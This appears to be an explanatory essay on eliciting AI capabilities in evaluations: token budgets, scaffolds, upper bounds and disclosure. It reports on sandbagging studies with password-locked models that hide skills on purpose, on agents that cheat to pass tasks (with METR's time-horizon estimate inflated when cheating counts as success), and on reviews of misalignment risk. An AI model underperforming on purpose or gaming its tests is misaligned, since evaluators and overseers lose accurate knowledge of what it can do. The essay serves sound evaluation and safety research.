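A later exercise, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), was harder because one team built the models to fool another. Prompting did not reliably recover the hidden skills. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the evaluation task restored full performance in every locked model, but demonstrations of other tasks, on which the models already performed normally, did not help.

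This seems to conflict with the 2024 study, in which demonstrations from a restricted domain often unlocked other skills. The results probably differ because Taylor's models underperformed only on selected tasks, so training on the other tasks had nothing to correct. Training on easier substitutes is therefore not a reliable option for an evaluator who can't demonstrate the task in question.

### Why outside evaluators often can't fine-tune

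A company that keeps its model's parameters secret may give outsiders only an interface that returns text, which doesn't let them train the model or examine its internal activity. In the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' exercise, the evaluators couldn't train the models but could examine their internal activity. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for AI companies, treats fine-tuning on similar tasks as a "bonus". It says outside evaluators should at least get a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and runs without the usual safeguards. That would deal with refusals, but not with other habits that only training can change.

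Evaluators also need demonstrations to train the model on. Taylor's team could use up to sixteen from Claude Opus 4.1, which was much stronger than the Llama model they were testing. Someone testing the strongest model available would have to get people to write the demonstrations, and on some tasks the model may already do better than those people.

### Do the locked models resemble ordinary ones?

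A password-locked model has the skill by design, and a modest amount of extra training suppresses it. One demonstration can be enough to restore the skill, but it can't teach a model to carry out a week-long research project. An ordinary model may fail because of a missing skill, a poor tool or a lost note, and we can infer little from password-locked models about how easy those problems are to fix. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons, and the 2024 study also distinguishes its models from those that fail naturally.

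Fine-tuning also sometimes raised the scores of Taylor's normal models, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything, or that users could have got the same result with a better prompt. The higher score is still the relevant one if the worry is that criminals could steal the model and train it themselves.

Password-locked models are most useful for testing the evaluators. If a procedure can't recover a skill that a locked model is known to have, we shouldn't be very confident in it when it finds nothing in an ordinary model. For this reason, METR suggests running a whole evaluation on a password-locked model.

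### Letting the agent work for longer

A setup also includes a token budget. Evaluators used to set modest limits because older agents soon got stuck and wasted any extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that by late 2025 such limits could hide what agents were able to do. About 8% of AISI's tasks remained unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

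Average success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. For a budget of T tokens, this means

success rate ≈ a + b log₂T

where b is the gain from one doubling. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points from about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points each. Another 25 points would require 1.25 billion tokens. The formula can't hold forever, since success stops at 100%, but it shows why finding the top of the curve gets expensive. A single run at AISI's limit was still affordable, at about $10 on average. Most of the expense came from running many tasks several times each.

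A low token limit affects long tasks most. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. In The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a limit below 30 million tokens.

AISI also calculated the length of cybersecurity task at which models succeed 80% of the time. For the best models, it was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the smaller budget also understated progress. With the larger budget, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper.

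### Which benchmarks reward a bigger budget?

The effect varies a lot by benchmark. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. The table shows how much the average score rose from evaluators' typical budget to a much larger one.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points |
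|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two programming benchmarks already had large typical budgets, so their small gains don't mean that agents can write software with few tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, scores stopped rising even though the usual budget is tiny. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the test used only twelve problems.

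The gains also depend on a generous scoring rule. Agents could submit up to 999 answers, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. In half of the runs, the software told the agent whether each answer was correct, and in those runs the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points instead of 8.3. Like pass@k, this scoring rule measures what someone with a perfect checker could get. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. Agents answering medical questions often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

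To judge whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score y at the full budget with the score at half of it:

g = (y(full) − y(half)) / log₁₀2

The measure g is the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a score rises from 58% at 5 million tokens to 59.5% at 10 million, g is 1.5/0.301, or about 5. They treated a curve as level when g was below 1. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the largest budget, even though the gains in the table look small.

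### What a flat curve means

If the score is still rising with the token budget when the test stops, a larger budget would probably raise it further. If the score has levelled off, more tokens don't help under that setup, but the scaffold may be the obstacle. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a system that restarts a stopped agent inside its old conversation. The agent rereads its decision to stop and usually stops again, so the extra tokens achieve little. The paper also cites a study in which agents at first improved faster than repeated independent attempts but fell behind as their sessions grew longer, which suggests that several short sessions could beat one long one.

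Splitting the budget across several runs helps in some cases and hurts in others. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, dividing it among ten runs raised the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions solved at least once from 42% to 61%, but lowered the scores of three of the newer models on FrontierMath. In *Infrathon* (2026), where agents optimise the software that AI systems run on, one long run beat several short ones in nine of twelve comparisons. An evaluator who sees a flat curve should therefore try spending the same tokens differently before attributing the plateau to the model.

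Some plateaus are harder to escape. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents tasked with improving another model through training. On the hardest benchmark, about 14 million additional tokens led to one more solved problem, which could have been chance. The agents kept refining their initial strategy instead of finding a better one. Suggesting another strategy might help, but the evaluator would then be supplying part of the solution.

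A token budget that was large enough for last year's models may also be too small for this year's. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, found that performance levelled off for models from every period it examined, but that newer models could put more tokens to use.

### Fitting the setup to the test

An evaluator who searches hard for a better score can also get one that is too high. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, 2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a command line, a Python tool and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages. It solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

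Some of that 29-point gap came from tailoring scaffolds to the benchmark rather than from better elicitation in general. Pimpale and colleagues noted that the leading scaffolds often had knowledge of the benchmark built in, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and writing test cases. Those prompts would be little use to an agent entering invoices. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the forecasts for simple and highly tuned agents were much closer together. Pimpale and colleagues thought this was probably because far less effort had gone into scaffolds for it.

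Pimpale and colleagues forecast that in January 2026 simple agents would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the best agents 87%. The forecast for simple agents was too low, since Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved 77% with the simple mini-swe-agent. They had warned that their method did not account for gains from reasoning and larger budgets.

Luck can inflate a score even when no scaffold contains special knowledge. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 setups on 100 questions, and each setup has a 50% chance of getting any given question right. The luckiest setup will score about 61%. It would score only about 50% on new questions, so the procedure ends with a single run on tasks not used in the search.

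METR treats a development score far above the test score as a warning of overfitting. It suggests also testing a version with less tuning, in case the extra tuning has made the agent worse at new tasks. Uneven results on one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, can be a sign of lucky guesses or a faulty test.

Evaluators need to read the successful runs as well, because an agent may have cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable.

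METR's guidelines are stricter about discarding successes than about repairing failures. After a model succeeds, evaluators should change the task and run it again only if the code has a clear bug or the task turns out to be much easier for people than the evaluators had measured. Otherwise, someone who wanted a low score could dismiss every success as spurious.

### What can support an upper bound?

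Unless luck or cheating inflated it, a score is only a lower bound on what the model could do, because an untried setup might score higher. Repeating the same test doesn't change that. If an agent fails a task 100 times in a row, its chance of success under that setup is probably below 3%, since a 3% chance would produce at least one success in 95% of such series. But the agent might still do better with a different scaffold. To put an upper bound on the model itself, evaluators therefore need evidence of how thoroughly they searched for better setups.

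A score that levels off is one such piece of evidence, especially if it stays flat when evaluators change the scaffold and how they spend tokens. Another is an independent team's failure to improve the score. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally to let another team try. It accepts that a team trying a hundred strategies might still find one that works. The second team's failure is stronger evidence if the team has as much skill, time and computing power as the people whose use of the model is in question.

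A public challenge can attract many more teams. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, a scaffold from an outside group raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to over 95%, so the first score was far below what the model could do. A large prize that goes unclaimed for a long time is better evidence of a real limit than one team's failure. However, entrants may tailor their scaffolds to the published tasks, and some tests, such as a detailed test of how to make a weapon, are too dangerous to publish.

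Since later techniques may get more out of the same model, evaluators can also add a safety margin. AISI cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power would have. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked whether the model fitted the historical trend in time horizons. It then extended the trend by six months and compared the result with the abilities an AI would need to cause serious harm. This forecast could be wrong if progress speeds up or the starting measurement is too low.

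AISI had estimated that the time horizon of the best models on its cybersecurity tasks doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 2.4 in six months. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million multiplied it by about 7. An evaluator who tested at the lower budget and added six months of expected progress would therefore still have underestimated what those models could already do.

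## Whose setup should an evaluation test, and what should it report?

Which setup to test and which score to report depend on the decision that someone will base on the result. The best score an evaluator can get from a model helps to judge what a skilled criminal could do with it, but is a poor guide to what office workers will get from a chat window.

### One model, three scores

Suppose three evaluators test the same model on finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. All the numbers are invented.

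| Decision | Setup | Score | Compare with | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A security company needs a model for its own software | A simple scaffold, the same for every model | 45% | A rival model's 50% | Choose the rival |
| A hospital may buy the finished product for its IT staff | The product as sold, used by the staff | 20% | The 30% that would justify the price | Don't buy |
| A government office must decide whether the model needs more safeguards | The best setup a specialist team can build in three months | 70% | The 60% it considers dangerous | Require them |

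If the hospital relied on either of the other scores, it would buy a product that its staff can't use well enough. If the government office relied on the 45% or the 20%, it would leave a dangerous model without safeguards. If the security company compared the 70% with the rival's 50%, it would choose the wrong model, because nobody has spent three months on the rival.

The hospital's test needs real users, because neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted how people would do in Bean's medical trial. It also goes out of date whenever the company changes the product, even if the model stays the same.

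Someone who wants to know what the model could do next year can't measure that yet, but they can start from the 70% and add an allowance for better scaffolds. The size of the allowance should depend on whether anyone could still act if the model turned out to be more capable than expected. A company that runs a model on its own servers can test it again in six months and add safeguards. If it has released the parameters for download, it can't recall the copies, so the allowance has to cover all the scaffolds that people might build for as long as they use the model.

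An evaluator can choose the allowance by looking at work such as programming, where companies have put a lot of effort into getting the most out of models. The evaluator then assumes that the same effort would make the model equally good at tasks that companies have neglected. This assumption is usually cautious, but it is hard to say what level of skill in negotiation, for example, matches a given programming score.

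### Should every model get the same scaffold?

Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. The first applies the same scaffold, unchanged, to every model (a **locked scaffold**). The second, a factorial design, varies both the model and the scaffold.

A locked scaffold prevents a company from gaining an advantage by building a better scaffold than its rivals. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other under a common scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with that scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Listing the 55.4% beside the other models' common-scaffold scores would make Claude look far better than the rest, although they might have gained just as much from scaffolds of their own.

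But the same scaffold can help some models more than others. Adding a search assistant to the common scaffold raised scores by only about two points but reversed the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax 2.5. A locked scaffold can also become outdated, as ARC Prize's standard setup did when it discarded reasoning that newer models needed.

Tailored scaffolds avoid this by giving each model a setup that suits it, which is also closer to what customers buy. But the scores then partly measure the skill and budget of the teams that built the scaffolds. Organisers could reduce this by giving every team the same time, tokens and practice tasks, though they can't make the teams equally skilled.

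A factorial design shows how much the ranking depends on the scaffold. The smallest version tests each of two models under each of two scaffolds, with the same tasks, scoring code and stopping rules throughout. This can be inexpensive. Zhang and colleagues compared three models under three scaffolds, using 1,800 attempts, for $216 in total. Long tasks and large collections of benchmarks can cost far more. Running the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in full cost over $47,000.

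The work of Hardy and colleagues helps with deciding how many scaffolds to use. If an evaluator has plenty of tasks and averages each model's results over n scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking approaches

reliability = V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction)/n)

With one scaffold, this equals the measure of agreement between scaffolds, which was about 0.54 for the three strongest models in Li's Terminal-Bench results. By this formula, using two scaffolds would raise the value to 0.70 and using four to 0.82, if they are typical of the scaffolds people might use.

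An evaluator can pay for the extra scaffolds by running fewer tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would cost $8,144, 83% less than the full set, and rank models with a reliability of about 0.71. If the aim is to rank models on agent tasks in general, spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks also works much better than taking them all from one (0.75 against 0.44).

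A locked scaffold is therefore good enough when one model is far ahead. When the leading models are close, evaluators should use several scaffolds or avoid naming a winner.

These figures apply only to rankings. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. This is a problem for safety rules, which usually depend on whether a model has reached a certain level of ability, not on how it ranks.

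### Testing for misuse

To judge the worst misuse, evaluators need to test the model with the best setup that a capable adversary could realistically build. They have to estimate the adversary's skill, money and time, and decide whether the adversary could fine-tune the model or avoid its safeguards.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, takes a similar approach. Companies that sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation when they test models for the most serious risks. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant misusers could realistically do. It must also match the scaffolds and tools the company expects people to use with the model. The code covers the government office's question but only part of the hospital's, because matching the tools is not the same as testing with real users.

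Evaluators can easily be wrong about what an adversary can reach. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of which came from its own teams or deliberate safety tests. But it concluded that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors that supplied the contractors. A misuse test that left the filters on would have underestimated what such a person could do.

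### What if METR has underestimated the models?

Safety evaluators also consider **misalignment**, the possibility that a model acts against its developer's intentions without a criminal directing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes catastrophic harm from misalignment as more likely to come from Anthropic's own use of its models than from customers' use. The most important setup to test for this risk is therefore the one Anthropic's own staff use.

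Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

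An underestimate of the models' capabilities would therefore weaken METR's conclusion. A simple formula shows how:

P(harm) = P(capable) × P(harm | capable)

As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 2% chance that it would cause one if it were capable, so the risk is 0.2%. If better elicitation raises the first figure to 60%, the risk rises to 1.2%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the model's training or safeguards. This is why a safety argument based on incapability needs good elicitation. Once a model is clearly capable, the argument has to rest on how unlikely it is to cause a catastrophe anyway, and METR found the evidence on that inadequate.

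The evidence about capabilities has gaps too. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In June, METR (2026) ran a short evaluation of Mythos 5, one of the two main models the report covers. METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks to seek a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not establish one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its results fitted the existing trend.

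METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the next version, Mythos 5.1, and ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Ten days leaves little time to examine failures, improve the setup and test again, so METR's estimate depends partly on how well Anthropic elicited the model's abilities.

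Earlier reviews also relied on models' limited capabilities, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) did for Claude Opus 4. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, but did not think Anthropic's report had shown this. Among other problems, the report relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

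This kind of argument gets harder to make as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk to be low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

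Underestimating the model's capabilities matters more for misalignment if Anthropic's own agents have better tools, larger token budgets and more skilled users than the evaluators' agents. This seems likely when outsiders have only ten days and an interface to the model. The best remedy is to test the model in the scaffolds that Anthropic's staff use, which requires the company to give evaluators access to them. A higher score that criminals could get by fine-tuning a stolen copy is less relevant, because it would reveal little about how the model behaves inside Anthropic.

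### Should evaluators publish their methods?

Some critics of public testing think that evaluators who elicit a model's abilities badly create false confidence, while those who do it well and publish their methods help companies build more capable agents and may help criminals too.

One reply is that evaluators have little to teach AI companies. METR's scaffolding improved a GPT-4 agent far less than OpenAI's training had. Companies that sell programming agents also have far more staff working on scaffolds than any evaluator does.

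This reply is convincing for programming but less so for tasks that companies have little commercial reason to work on, such as making a biological weapon. For such tasks, a published method could add much more, and a test without a good method is more likely to miss what the model can do.

Evaluators can sometimes avoid the dilemma by publishing the finding and keeping the method secret. If an old model gave usable instructions for a weapon in response to a strange prompt, governments would need to know about it, but the public wouldn't need the prompt. Secrecy matters most for models people have already downloaded, because nobody can withdraw them once the method is public.

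Secrecy makes the finding harder to check, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example, although the secrets were Anthropic's, not METR's. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds of evidence are missing. They still have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR says much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

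A sensible compromise is to publish full methods for ordinary benchmarks. For tests of dangerous abilities, evaluators could publish only the score, the amount of effort and the general type of method, and give the details to a second evaluator who can repeat the test.

The dilemma also matters less if models have few hidden abilities left. Some researchers think companies' training now brings out most of the abilities that are easy to elicit, at least on the kinds of task used in training. Sceptics reply that elicitation methods could gradually stop working as models become more advanced, and that this would be hard to distinguish from a model lacking the ability. One test would be to apply today's methods to the best models from 6, 12 and 18 months ago and see how close they come to the scores of today's best models. If the older models stayed far behind, that would suggest better elicitation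 adds little compared with better models, though it couldn't rule out that undiscovered methods would add more.

### What should a report disclose?

Whatever setup evaluators choose, readers need to know what it was. Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent benchmark result come with a "Harness Card" that describes the scaffold under seven headings:

- execution, such as time limits and network access;
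- tools and their error messages;
- context, including memory and compaction;
- scheduling, which covers retries and stopping rules;
- observability, meaning which logs the scaffold keeps;
- verification of the agent's work;
- governance, such as permissions and human approval.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for papers that test an existing model on practical work. Current guidelines for clinical trials and prediction models don't cover such studies. The checklist includes the model as well as the setup, because their audit found that many papers on reasoning models don't report whether reasoning was on. They want journals to enforce the checklist, and funders to require this kind of disclosure and pay for access to current models.

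The two proposals overlap, and a short disclosure can draw on both. This one describes a real result from Zhang and colleagues, for GLM-5.1 with their most elaborate scaffold:

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare the effect of changing the scaffold with that of changing the model |
| Model and settings | GLM-5.1 through its maker's service, default settings, at most 4,096 tokens per response |
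| Date | After 23 April 2026, when the researchers chose the models |
| Tasks | 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, sampled to preserve the mix of difficulty |
| Tools | Only those relevant to the task, with short descriptions and structured error messages |
| Memory | 32,000 tokens, with summaries of older steps and a search that retrieves up to five of them |
| Limits | 50 steps per task, 120 seconds per step |
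| Retries and checks | Up to three tries after some errors, a self-check at each step, return to an earlier state if something goes wrong |
| Runs and scores | Two runs, 66% and 65% |
| Other setups and cost | 52.5% with the minimal scaffold and 56.5% with the improved one; $21.39 for the final runs with this scaffold |

"Default settings" is the least informative entry in a description of an evaluation's setup, because a company can change its defaults without renaming the model. A better description would give the exact model version, the reasoning effort and the dates of the runs.

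The report on a product test should also describe the users and any instructions they received. The report on a misuse test should state whether the model's refusals and filters were active, and how much time specialists spent on elicitation. When a company lets outsiders test its model, the report should disclose who could change the text. METR, for example, says that Anthropic could edit METR's summary on Mythos 5.1 and could have vetoed the October review, though in that case the company removed nothing.

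Disclosure doesn't stop a tester from trying twenty scaffolds and describing only the one that gave the most convenient score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not solve this. It would help if testers had to list every setup they tried, as in the last row of the table, and say before the final run which score they would report.
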